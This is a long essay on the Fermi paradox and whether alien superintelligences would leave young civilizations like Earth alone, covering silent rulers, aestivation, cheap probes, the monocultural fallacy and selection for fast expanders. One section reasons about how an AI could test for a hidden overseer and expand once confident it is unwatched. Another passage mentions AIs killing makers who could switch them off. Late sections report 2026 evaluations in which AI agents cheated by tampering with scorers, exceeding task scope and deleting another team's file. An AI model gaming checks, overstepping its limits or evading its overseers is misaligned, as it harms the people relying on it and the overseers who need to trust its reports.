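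Rebels inside the territory are a smaller problem. Hanson and colleagues argue that the groups that expand tend to take over, whatever most individuals want, but this holds only if nobody stops them. Vinding's rulers are already everywhere, so a faction that tried to break away would be outnumbered from the start.

### Why wait so long, and for what?

If the rulers want no rivals, they could avoid a lot of trouble by acting while a planet has only microbes. Vinding answers that they would learn the most from the last stage before a civilization matches them, because so much changes during it and because a civilization at that stage resembles the distant equals they may have to face.

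The last stage is also the most dangerous. The rulers face the same calculation as the zookeepers, but they risk losing their territory instead of a future partner. If they value that territory as much as a billion years of watching one planet, waiting is worthwhile only while the yearly chance of a rival's escape is below one in a billion. They could be that confident about a civilization that has only spears, but once it starts building AI, they would have to know a great deal about its computers.

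This suggests that cautious rulers would step in early, perhaps when the first computers appear and well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Humans have had computers for about eighty years, and nobody has noticed any interference. If there are silent rulers, they must be extremely sure they can stop us, value what they learn very highly, or already be interfering in ways we can't detect.

The three writers would set different triggers for intervention. In Vinding's essay on optimized futures, the trigger is technology close to the limits of physics, where even the oldest civilization can't improve further. Vinding estimates that computing power could reach those limits within about 250 years at current growth rates. Lane's trigger is an unacceptable level of danger, and he suspects that superintelligence is the most threatening technology. Hanson's aliens care mainly about colonies,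 though their rules might cover AI too.

A superintelligence confined to one planetary system might have technology as good as the rulers' but would have only a tiny fraction of their resources. Confident rulers could tolerate it until it tried to launch self-replicating probes, because a launch is a definite event and they would have only one system to watch before then. But a superintelligence might be able to hide a launch, especially if its probes weighed as little as the 30-gram ones that Armstrong and Sandberg designed. Rulers who took that possibility seriously would act before the superintelligence existed. So would rulers who had banned advanced AI at home, as Hanson's aliens might have, because they would be the least able to match a superintelligence.

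In Alexander's bargain, building a superintelligence gives a civilization a protector, but under silent rulers it might get the civilization destroyed. If the rulers respond only to expansion, humans could build a superintelligence and stay safe by keeping it at home. That wouldn't help if the rulers respond to the superintelligence itself, and we couldn't find out which it was beforehand, because they stay silent until they act.

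## AIs that hold back for their own reasons: staying home, sleeping or sending only quiet probes

Vinding's rulers leave young civilizations alone because they want to learn from them. An AI could also leave Earth alone without wanting anything from its people, because it has no use for distant stars, expects to get more out of them later, or fears punishment. These hypotheses don't require a superintelligence to be kind to strangers or curious about them. But such an AI hasn't committed to leaving its neighbours alone, so they are safe only while its own plans keep it away.

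### Would a rational AI bother to expand?

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* that AI might end a civilization's wish to settle the Galaxy. The independent researcher Sergey Ivliev summarises Popov's reasoning in a reply from the following month, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. As civilizations become too complex for their members to manage, they let AI take part in the most important decisions. If a civilization wanted to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would see no point in it.

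Ivliev finds an early form of the idea in a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht. Albrecht expected computers and AI to become central to the conquest of space, with humans perhaps only passengers in systems they had built. He also thought the technology needed for expansion could change people's reasons for wanting it.

Human spaceflight gives Popov some support. The United States sent astronauts to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union, and stopped within four years of the first landing. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, a perfectly rational AI could still want glory for its makers, and so have good reason to put monuments to them on every planet it can reach. Ivliev agrees that AI may put an end to flags and heroic crews, but thinks it would still approve of expansion that protects life and knowledge.

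John Smart expects advanced civilizations to stop broadcasting and turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computers. Ivliev replies that a civilization could do most of its thinking at home and still send out a few probes as insurance.

*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* raises a different objection to Rees and Livio's suggestion that AIs may not be expansionist. It finds it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then have no interest in expanding. But an AI with a purely local goal might kill the only beings who could switch it off and still have no use for other stars. Other AIs might outlive their makers without killing them.

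An AI that stays home for any of these reasons wouldn't stop anyone else from taking Earth, and it might take Earth itself if its needs changed. A star like the Sun shines steadily for only about 10 billion years, so even an AI that prefers to stay home may eventually have to move.

### Probes too cheap to refuse

In his main reply to Popov, Ivliev describes a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilization crosses it when its machines can mine, build, repair and expand industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings, and can launch probes to nearby stars. He guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years away.

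Beyond that point, sending a probe takes very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a large power station produces in about half a day. The probe would take 10,000 years to travel 100 light years and about ten million to cross the Galaxy. At 10 per cent of light speed, it would need a hundred times the energy and a tenth of the time.

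Ivliev's energy estimate leaves out the engine and the need to slow down on arrival. By a rough calculation, a rocket whose exhaust also left at 1 per cent of light speed would need about 64 kilograms of propellant to speed the probe up and then stop it. The exhaust would take more than six times the estimated energy, but that is still only about three days' output from the power station.

Ivliev lists several things an AI might want from such probes. They could keep copies of its knowledge and its makers' genomes far from any disaster at home, study living planets up close, and run backup computers. He puts the case for sending them as

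*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance in a billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value it puts on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the probes as a share of its energy budget. A civilization using 10¹⁶ watts, around 500 times what humans use now, could launch one probe a year for about one seven-billionth of its energy. If it valued its survival at no more than that whole budget, the probes would pay for themselves as long as *p* was above one in seven billion.

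### When a backup is a risk

The inequality leaves out the danger that probes themselves create. They might malfunction and turn on their makers, lead a hostile power back to the home planet, or break a ban that some older civilization enforces. If *r* is the chance that the probes cause a catastrophe, the condition becomes

(*p* − *r*)*V* > *c*

When *c* is tiny, the choice depends on whether *p* is larger than *r*. An AI that considers its own probes more dangerous than the disasters they protect against should stay home, even if sending the probes takes no resources.

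Ivliev accepts that unlimited self-copying is dangerous, as Sagan and Newman warned in 1983. He proposes probes that would copy themselves slowly, be checked regularly and shut down under certain conditions. In his example, a civilization sends one probe to each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, launching one a year. If each successful probe builds two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. The limits would have to hold in every one. Ivliev says the civilization could still shut down any of them, but an order to a probe 10,000 light years away would take 10,000 years to arrive.

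It is also unclear why a civilization that wanted backups would go so far. If each of ten backups had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion, and an eleventh would add hardly any protection. The 10,000 systems in the first stage of Ivliev's example, about one ten-millionth of the Galaxy's stars, would be more than enough. A civilization that stopped there would probably never come near Earth, although drifting stars would slowly carry its backups around the Galaxy.

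Curiosity is a better reason to keep going, because every living planet is different. An AI that could see oxygen in Earth's atmosphere from far away might well send a probe to look. So Ivliev's argument is fairly strong for civilizations that want to study life and weak for those that only want insurance.

### Why Ivliev thinks nobody reached the threshold

From these estimates, Ivliev infers that old, stable civilizations with self-running industry in space probably never arose in the part of the Galaxy from which they could have reached us. If even one had arisen long ago, its probes would have had time to get here hundreds of times over, and nobody has found any. He also considers that such civilizations might exist but expand very sparsely, send probes too faint for us to notice, or all refuse to send any. He prefers the explanation that they never arose because it doesn't require universal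 restraint.

His hypothesis therefore places the main obstacle before the threshold. Life and intelligence may be fairly common, but few civilizations may survive the combined difficulty of controlling AI, governing powerful technology and building self-sustaining industry in space. The astronomer Michael Garrett has similarly proposed that AI destroys civilizations before they can settle a second planet.

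The inference conflicts with another part of the hypothesis. Ivliev expects successful probes to be small, use little power and hibernate for long periods, and he admits that searches for artefacts in the Solar System are underdeveloped. Probes that fit this description more closely would be harder to find, so their apparent absence would prove less.

Ivliev suggests that ethical limits might lead probes to settle on airless worlds and watch living ones without landing. Even without ethics, a quiet probe nearby might leave Earth alone for practical reasons, choosing an asteroid because it has useful metals, weak gravity and no weather. People would be safe because the probe preferred to be elsewhere. If they started mining that asteroid, the probe would have a reason to interfere.

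### Sleeping until the universe is colder

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest that advanced civilizations are sleeping through the present era because the universe is still too warm for efficient computing. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season.

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, a result in physics about the energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases information. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* costs at least

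*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature of the surroundings halves the cost. Some computations are reversible and avoid it, but every computer eventually has to correct errors and clear memory, which means erasing bits.

Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at about 3 kelvin. At that temperature, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²² bit erasures. The radiation cools exponentially as space expands, but accelerating expansion also produces a faint radiation of its own, which keeps the universe from cooling below about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The universe should reach that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, and each joule would then support about 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does now. Converting Earth's matter to energy at that point would support more computation than the whole observable universe would support now.

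An AI probably couldn't get the full benefit of waiting for the universe to cool. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, errors come mainly from quantum effects, so further cooling no longer helps to prevent them. The paper suggests that it might be sensible to wake up when the universe reaches that temperature, in about 270 billion years. Each joule will then support about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

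The AI's own heat is another obstacle. A civilization that filled a region 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light years) in radius and used a total of one watt would warm itself to 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, which is ten billion billion times the final temperature of the universe. To run near that final temperature, it would have to pause for about 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. An AI whose sense of time depended on its computing speed wouldn't notice the pauses.

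Even a 300-million-fold gain is worth waiting for only if the AI is extremely safe. If its yearly chance of losing everything is constant, it breaks even on a 270-billion-year wait when that chance is about one in 14 billion. At one in a billion, it would almost certainly lose everything before it woke. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković think mature civilizations could reduce their risks to very low levels and keep enough backups to survive, but this is a demanding standard.

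### Does an AI have to wait?

In 2019 Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel challenged the thermodynamics of the aestivation hypothesis. They argued that it assumes a computer can get rid of disorder only by releasing heat into the cosmic background, when the computer could instead transfer the disorder to anything that is still orderly.

For example, a computer that needs to clear one bit can swap it for a blank bit on a memory tape. The tape becomes one bit more disordered, and the computer gets a clean bit without releasing the heat that Landauer's principle would otherwise require. Each erasure uses up one blank bit, whatever the temperature. According to the three critics, today's universe contains vast stores of matter and energy that could serve as the tape, and waiting for the universe to cool wouldn't get more erasures out of each blank bit.

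*That is not dead which can eternal lie* allows that an orderly reservoir, such as a collection of aligned particle spins, could be used to erase information, but adds that making one would presumably take work unless an AI found one in nature. The critics answer that such reservoirs are already plentiful in nature.

An AI could use these reservoirs while it waited for its remaining energy to become more valuable, which seems to remove the strongest reason for sleeping now. Sleeping could also be wasteful, because stars use up order as they scatter their light. The aestivation paper treats starlight as a minor loss, since a typical star radiates less than a thousandth of its mass, but mass is the wrong measure if order is the scarce resource.

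The rebuttal makes it much less likely that AIs would typically choose long inactivity, and an AI that is awake has more reason to use the matter around Earth. Some AIs might still sleep because they have other reasons to prefer the far future or because they are mistaken about the physics.

### What a sleeping AI's guards would do

In the aestivation hypothesis, a civilization, unlike one that stays home, first spreads over a huge region to claim resources and sleeps only after securing them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out that if it slept without guards, latecomers might take its territory. They expect it to leave machines to prevent anyone, including its own members, from reducing the territory's value. One example they give is a ban on launching self-copying probes for large-scale colonization.

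For a young civilization, the guards matter much more than the sleeper. They would probably ignore nearly everything humans do now. The energy people use in a year is equivalent to about seven tonnes of matter, while the Sun turns about four million tonnes into light every second, so guards that leave the Sun alone have no reason to object to power stations. Humans could probably build a superintelligence without breaking the rule, as long as it didn't try to take over other star systems. Very cautious guards might still act sooner, for the same reasons as Vinding's rulers.

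The aestivation paper says that a civilization which tolerates young ones in its territory must either limit their technology or eventually bring them into its own system. It also considers ignoring small newcomers, which might take fewer resources than fighting them, or preventing any from appearing. Humanity's existence rules out the last policy here. The paper suggests that a civilization might be more generous if it is unsure of its own values, leaving room for aliens whose different goals could turn out to be valid.

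The sleeper wakes when the universe is cold enough, and a young civilization can't change that date by becoming wise or staying harmless. Once awake, the sleeper starts using its resources, which may include the star systems where others live. Humans in their present form would be long gone by then. Any descendants who had obeyed the ban on expansion would still be confined to a small territory, and so in a poor position to negotiate.

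### Restraint from fear of a test

According to a 2025 argument, a superintelligence has another selfish reason to hold back. It may be inside a simulation built to test it, or an older intelligence may be watching it from beyond the region it can see. Because nothing travels faster than light, it can never search everywhere and rule this out. So it should act as if someone is always watching, avoid aggressive expansion and protect weaker beings, because how it treats them may be part of the test.

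The argument also rests partly on the quiet sky as evidence that expansion is a losing strategy. This is weak evidence, because the sky would look the same if no other AI had ever existed.

A more serious problem is that the AI doesn't know what the tester wants. A tester might want an AI that spares the weak, but might equally want one that gathers resources quickly or follows its original instructions exactly. An engineer testing a mining machine would fail one that refused to dig. The chance of being tested gives the AI a reason for restraint only if it thinks testers are more likely to punish expansion than holding back, or would punish expansion more severely.

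Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is in a test, and that 60 per cent of testers would punish expansion while 40 per cent would punish restraint, equally severely. Expanding then raises its chance of punishment by only 0.2 percentage points, from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. Since there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody is testing it, the AI should hold back only if the harm from punishment would be at least about 500 times as large as the gain from expanding. Evidence that most testers value mercy would change this result, but the argument includes none.

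The AI could act without being certain that it is alone, which it can never be. It could begin with a small step, such as taking over one lifeless asteroid, and see whether anyone objected. If a tester who opposed expansion would step in nine times out of ten, an uninterrupted first step would cut the odds that such a tester exists to about a tenth of what they were. A patient tester might wait for a bigger offence, so the AI would still have some reason for caution. The AI would hold back less as it grew more confident that it was alone, whether or not the civilizations around it had become safer or wiser.

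## How likely is it that many independent AIs would all hold back?

An AI that stays home or sleeps does not protect Earth from other AIs. Unless someone polices the Galaxy, people here are safe only if every AI that could reach them decides not to interfere. This is the main objection to all restraint hypotheses.

### The monocultural fallacy

Hart objected in 1975 that a lack of interest in space would have to persist in every civilization to explain why none came to Earth. If it kept the inhabitants of a planet he called Vega III from visiting in 600,000 BC, their descendants in 599,000 BC might still have felt differently, as might any later generation. Even if the Vegans never changed, that would explain only their own absence, not why nobody came from Procyon IV or Sirius II.

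Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, use the term "monocultural fallacy" for taking an explanation that could fit one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species in the Galaxy's history. One of their examples is the idea that older species won't let immature ones join an interstellar club.

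A single species can also contain many cultures. Before the 15th century, most Europeans had little wish to cross the Atlantic, but as Wright and colleagues point out, small groups of them did it twice. Settling other stars would divide a species further, because colonies that wait a lifetime for a reply can't act together. Expansion could continue even if very few colonies wanted it. In the paper's deliberately pessimistic model, one slow ship from each settled system every 10,000 years is enough to fill the Galaxy within a billion years, because the motion of the stars also spreads the settlements.

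In *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis*, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) review the proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox and conclude that technological civilizations are either extremely rare in the Galaxy or deliberately hiding from us. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, they reason that traits such as a taste for colonizing must vary between civilizations, so the more civilizations there have been, the more of them will have been keen colonizers, yet we don't see any.

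That reasoning also counts against the zoo hypothesis, because all these civilizations would have to agree on the zoo's rules and perhaps keep them for billions of years. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch find the same problem in Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, whose narrator notices that different races tend to have different policies for the galaxy. In his 2026 paper, Crawford concludes that the zoo hypothesis doesn't work in a crowded galaxy either, which leaves the rarity of civilizations as the only explanation.

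Wright and colleagues do see a gap in Hart's argument. Although it is hard to believe that no civilization in a crowded galaxy ever settles a new star, it is easier to believe that none of those that happened to visit the Solar System chose to stay, especially if there were few of them.

### What the arithmetic requires

Suppose that 1,000 AIs could reach Earth, and that each has a 0.99 probability of leaving it alone, independently of the others. The probability that they all do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. For an even chance that all 1,000 hold back, each would need a probability of about 0.9993. If only 20 of them ever came near the Solar System, a probability of 0.99 each would give an 82 per cent chance that they all leave Earth alone.

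These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. AIs that live under the same physics may resemble one another in ways that nobody on Earth knows about. One way to allow for this is to suppose that they all have the same probability *p* of holding back, but that we don't know what it is. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that *n* AIs all hold back is

∫₀¹ *pⁿ* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

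For 1,000 AIs this is 1 in 1,001, about 23 times the earlier result, even though the average value of *p* has fallen from 0.99 to 0.5. The chance is higher because *p* may now be almost exactly 1. Someone who suspects that nearly all AIs behave the same way, whether or not they hold back, should give extra weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1. One standard way of doing that raises the chance to about 1 in 56.

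Another possibility is that a single common cause makes every AI hold back. If the probability of such a cause is *q*, and *r* is the chance that they would all hold back without it, the total is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*

This can't be less than *q*. As the number of AIs grows, *r* shrinks towards zero but *q* stays the same. The last column of the table assumes that *q* is 5 per cent and that the AIs are otherwise independent.

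| AIs able to reach Earth | Independent, 0.99 each | Shared but unknown probability | 5% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 1% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 0.0001% | 5% |

If each AI is very likely to hold back, ten could all do so without any special explanation, but restraint by all of a thousand would depend almost entirely on a common cause. Wright and colleagues say that anyone who defends the restraint explanation by assuming only a few civilizations has admitted that intelligence is rare. This is fair, but a galaxy with ten ancient AIs would still be very different from an empty one, and we would still need to know why none of the ten had interfered here. Civilizations could be both rare and restrained, which is easy to miss when the only options considered are a zoo and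 an empty galaxy.

The value of *q* also affects what we can infer from an untouched Earth. Suppose we initially think an empty galaxy and one with 1,000 capable AIs are equally likely. Earth is certain to be untouched in the empty galaxy and has a 5 per cent chance of being untouched in the crowded one. Finding Earth untouched then lowers the probability of the crowded galaxy from 50 per cent to just under 5 per cent, if we ignore the selection effect that people can find themselves only on planets nobody has used up.

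A common cause has to be extremely reliable to make every AI hold back. If each AI has a 0.9999 probability of holding back, 1,000 AIs will all do so about 90 per cent of the time, but a million almost never will.

The AIs don't all need the same motive, however. One might have no use for distant stars, another might fear punishment, and a third might want to study us. Suppose there are four motives, each enough by itself to restrain 80 per cent of AIs, independently of the other three. Only one AI in 625 would then lack all four, and the chance that 1,000 AIs all hold back would be about 20 per cent. The monocultural fallacy is therefore most damaging to hypotheses that rely on a single motive. But 80 per cent is a high estimate, since most of the motives proposed so far would not restrain AIs with many of the possible goals.

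Artificial intelligence also weakens the part of Hart's objection that concerns time. An AI that never changed its goals might have to decide only once. If it instead reconsidered its policy every million years, with a 0.1 per cent chance of changing it each time, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a billion years. Fixed goals don't answer the part of the objection that concerns separate civilizations, such as those on Procyon IV and Sirius II, because their AIs would have goals of their own.

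### What could make them all hold back?

Every AI in the Galaxy faces some of the same strategic facts. Signals and ships take a long time to cross interstellar distances, older powers may be watching, and war destroys resources. If these facts make interference a bad idea for almost any goal, a capable AI should work that out without talking to anyone. Acausal bargains, which AIs would reach by reasoning about each other rather than communicating, would be one example. But AIs with different goals can respond differently to the same facts. An AI that values each additional star as much as the first will take risks that a more easily satisfied one won't, so the facts would have to deter even the AIs that always want more.

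Shared strategic facts might also make every AI expand. If one civilization has reason to occupy the universe just to keep rivals out, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, so do all the others, and each knows that the rest are reasoning the same way. This is a serious reason to doubt that AIs would stay home, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would spare young civilizations, because an AI that occupies a galaxy only to keep rivals out doesn't have to disturb anyone living there.

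Bostrom thinks AIs on different planets may all go wrong in the same direction, and similar training might be the reason. Rewarding a system when it succeeds is such a simple method that many civilizations might discover it. A shared fault would help us only if it happened to make AIs passive. If it made them pursue some measurable target without limit, it would give them all the same reason to expand.

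Selection might remove aggressive civilizations. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) quotes two versions of this idea. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis thought that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive its limits, so "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" would soon populate the Galaxy. Sagan and Newman argued that warlike civilizations don't last long once they have weapons that can destroy them, and that the survivors are already used to living with others in mutual respect.

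Such a filter would have to be very strict to remove every aggressive civilization. Suppose that half of all civilizations are aggressive, that 99.9 per cent of those destroy themselves, and that all the peaceful ones survive. About one survivor in 1,000 would still be aggressive, and a group of 1,000 survivors would have only a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Wright and colleagues add that self-destruction removes aggressive civilizations only for a limited time, because a species with self-sufficient colonies can survive the loss of a planet. AI makes the filter even less effective, because an aggressive AI that destroyed its makers would itself survive without ever having had to learn to live with others.

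A restrained majority that punishes defectors is more promising, because not every AI has to be restrained. Among the same 1,000 independent AIs, each with a 0.99 probability of restraint, about ten will be defectors. If the others catch each defector 99 per cent of the time before it does any harm, the chance that no defector succeeds rises from 0.004 per cent to about 90 per cent. Fear of the majority might raise it further by discouraging some defectors from trying.

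To stop defectors, a majority that leaves young civilizations alone would also have to watch one another and be ready to fight for planets they have no use for. AIs that hold back because they prefer to stay home or sleep wouldn't help. The majority also has to exist before the defectors do, since an aggressive AI that arose early would face little opposition. A single AI that arose early and enforced restraint would avoid both problems, but only because the other AIs' motives would no longer matter.

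### Splinter groups

Armstrong and Sandberg call the assumption behind most of these explanations "uniformity of motive". It requires only that all aliens able both to expand and to stop others from expanding dislike expansion. They consider even this a demanding assumption, because one dissatisfied group inside a civilization might be enough to break the pattern.

As a civilization's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups within it have enough energy to launch probes. Ivliev similarly thinks that probes become so useful, and take so few resources, that at least one civilization will launch them. Because the universe is expanding, fugitives who left fast enough for a very distant galaxy could get permanently out of reach.

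But a group that flees towards the edge of the visible universe is unlikely to stop at Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that escapees would transform much of the universe, and suggest that the police probes sent to stop them might have a larger effect. The rulers who sent those probes could then protect Earth or take it.

AI could make splinter groups less likely within one civilization if all its probes kept the same fixed goal. Armstrong and Sandberg find it much harder to believe that civilizations that have never met would all behave the same way.

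### Does selection favour the fastest expanders?

Even a small group of defectors could matter a great deal if it grew faster than everyone else. Hanson's 1998 paper models a wave of colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, gather resources there, and launch more ships, which he calls seeds. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

*G* = *N*/*A*

where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip.

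If *G* were greater than 1 at the front of the wave, colonists there would be multiplying. Some of their descendants could then give up a little of that growth to leave sooner or fly further, and they would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until *G* at the front falls to exactly 1, when there is no growth left to give up and everyone there travels at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain. This happens whatever the first colonists wanted, because those who put other goals ahead of speed fall behind.

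Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, and that the process runs long enough for selection to dominate. An AI that kept all its colonies loyal would violate most of these assumptions. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome for humanity's descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

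The likelihood that all would hold back also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* notes that short hops between stars produce many generations and give selection plenty of time to act, while long-range colonization produces few. Suppose one strain starts as one in 10,000 probes and leaves 1 per cent more descendants per generation than the rest. After 1,000 generations it would be about two thirds of the total. After two generations, which may be all that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes need, its share would hardly have changed.

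Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) discusses how large an advantage pure expanders would have. In its thought experiment, two neighbouring civilizations start to expand at about the same time. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives. If building happy societies slows the Eudaimonians down, the Locusts will take nearly everything. But the Eudaimonians could spread first and build those societies afterwards, which might slow them down very little.

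Sparing young civilizations would probably slow an AI down even less. If 10,000 of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars had inhabitants worth protecting, an expanding AI would have to skip only one star in ten million. Selection for speed would therefore quickly weed out AIs that stay home, but it would barely penalise those that expand and leave inhabited planets alone. It wouldn't favour them either, so how common they were would still depend on what their makers had wanted.

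In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind the front of the colonization wave hurry to catch up, and few of them stay to begin slow projects. He finds that a region the wave has already crossed could contain isolated oases like ours, surrounded by large amounts of unused resources. Colonists might therefore have left Earth alone without intending to spare it. But Hanson sees no obvious reason why such colonists would hide, and he expects the wave to have left rubbish and exhaust behind.

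### Several developers on one planet

The calculations so far assume each civilization has one AI. On Earth, several companies are building powerful AIs at once, and other civilizations might do the same. Whether all of those AIs would have to hold back depends on how they interact.

If one AI gains control of its planet before any other can launch a probe, only its motives matter. With 1,000 civilizations, there are then only 1,000 chances for something to go wrong, no matter how many developers each one had. This assumes that the winner is no less likely to be restrained than the others. A race might favour developers who skip safety checks or AIs that are readier to seize control. If each civilization has five AIs, each with a 99 per cent chance of being restrained, and an unrestrained AI always beats restrained ones, the chance that a civilization ends up with a restrained AI falls to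 about 95 per cent.

If the five AIs share power and each can launch probes without the others' permission, all five have to hold back. Across 1,000 civilizations, that makes 5,000 independent decisions, and the chance that all 5,000 are decisions to hold back is about 1 in 7 × 10²¹. The chance is the same if the AIs race and the least restrained one always wins. But if the AIs can block one another's launches, one that cares about young civilizations might be enough to restrain the other four.

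Today's models provide a little evidence about how similar AIs from different developers would be. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

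OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 per cent, so two models from one company can differ more than models from rival companies. Even the lowest rate doesn't meet Hart's standard, which requires restraint every time. If runs were independent, an agent that cheated 0.8 per cent of the time would have a 45 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without cheating.

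The tracker's results are evidence only that separately trained models can behave very differently. Not cheating on a computing task is very different from leaving a weaker civilization alone, and an agent that never cheats might still do great harm if someone assigned it a harmful task.

Other tests found a fault that models from different companies share. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from cybersecurity tests that counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so. The rates ran from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告*, and AISI treats them as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may have missed some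 cases. AISI thinks the behaviour depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is.

Today's models seem to share a tendency to break rules, though its strength varies greatly between them. Some of the similarity may come from their shared human background and from companies copying one another's methods. But if the tendency comes from rewarding a system for reaching a target, AIs elsewhere may well share it, and this common cause would make them less likely to keep a rule of restraint.

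## What searches of the sky can and cannot show

Telescopes and spacecraft might find evidence about whether AIs elsewhere are holding back, a question nobody can settle by argument alone. The evidence they could find depends on the kind of restraint.

| Kind of restraint | What it might leave to find |
|---|---|
| Staying home and building on a large scale | Infrared heat from around one star |
| Spreading quietly, or watching from close by | Small machines on the Moon, on asteroids or in orbit |
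| Watching from home through telescopes | Nothing near Earth |
| Keeping everyone out of the Solar System | Nothing near Earth, except perhaps drifting debris |
| Hiding perfectly | Nothing anywhere |

### Testable and untestable zoos

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu divide the zoo hypothesis into two versions, according to whether extraterrestrials are hiding on purpose. If they are, the hypothesis is untestable, because we can credit them with any technology and so explain away every failed search. In the extreme case, they surround us with a virtual planetarium that shows an empty universe. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu compare the untestable version to a faith and set it aside.

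In the testable version, a probe between 1 and 10 metres across is somewhere in the Solar System. Nobody has tried to hide it, and we haven't noticed it because we haven't looked closely enough. Further searching will either find the probe or make its existence less likely.

The testable version of the zoo hypothesis, in which probes are not hidden, loses much of the original idea that someone is deliberately leaving us alone. An unhidden probe might belong to someone who only wanted to survey the planets and never made that decision. Finding it would show that somebody had sent it, but we would still have to work out why it hadn't interfered. Dividing the hypothesis into hidden and unhidden versions also leaves out keepers who try to hide but make mistakes, or who can hide their machines but not their waste. These are the keepers that a search has the best chance of catching while they hide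 from us.

### Listening for signals

Most of the effort has gone into looking for signals, and neither radio nor laser searches have found one that astronomers accept. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) gives the planet K2-18b as a recent example. Astronomers had reported possible traces there of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that on Earth comes overwhelmingly from marine life. Others then searched from two sites for artificial signals from the planet and found no good candidates. We can learn little about restraint from that result, because we would expect the same silence from a lifeless planet, an ocean of microbes or a civilization that keeps quiet.

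Listening also works only if the sender and the listener exist at roughly the same time, allowing for the signal's travel time. Crawford illustrates the problem with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations from how often they arise and how long they last. On very optimistic assumptions, one new civilization appears in the Galaxy each year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist at any moment. The nearest would then probably be several thousand light years away, and we could easily have missed them all.

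But over the Galaxy's history, about ten billion of these civilizations would have come and gone. Some 4.5 billion of them would have arisen since the Solar System formed, and if only one in a million of those had sent something here, that would make 4,500 visits. A search of the Solar System could find traces from any time in its 4.5-billion-year history, which Crawford considers the great advantage of such a search over listening for signals.

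This advantage is largest for civilizations that die out. The keepers in most restraint hypotheses are supposed to exist now, often as AIs that last for billions of years, so bad timing can't explain why we don't hear them. Searching nearby might still reveal what other visitors left behind before anyone imposed a rule of restraint.

### Looking for heat

Machines eventually give off the energy they use as heat, so if a civilization surrounded its star with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, they would glow in the infrared. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (Pinault, Lacki and colleagues, 2026) takes the strongest current limit on how common Dyson spheres are from Project Hephaistos, which examined about five million stars and found seven candidates. At least one was a background galaxy. If all seven are false alarms, at most about one star in 1.5 million has a detectable Dyson sphere,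 with 95 per cent confidence.

*Project Hephaistos* (2026), the third paper in the series, examines ten of the candidates, all stars with unexplained infrared light, and warns that waste heat is an ambiguous sign. The fourth, *Project Hephaistos* (2026), reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidates. It discusses the possibility that very red objects far behind the stars happen to line up with them, and cites evidence that the apparent positions of most of the original candidates shifted, which would fit that explanation.

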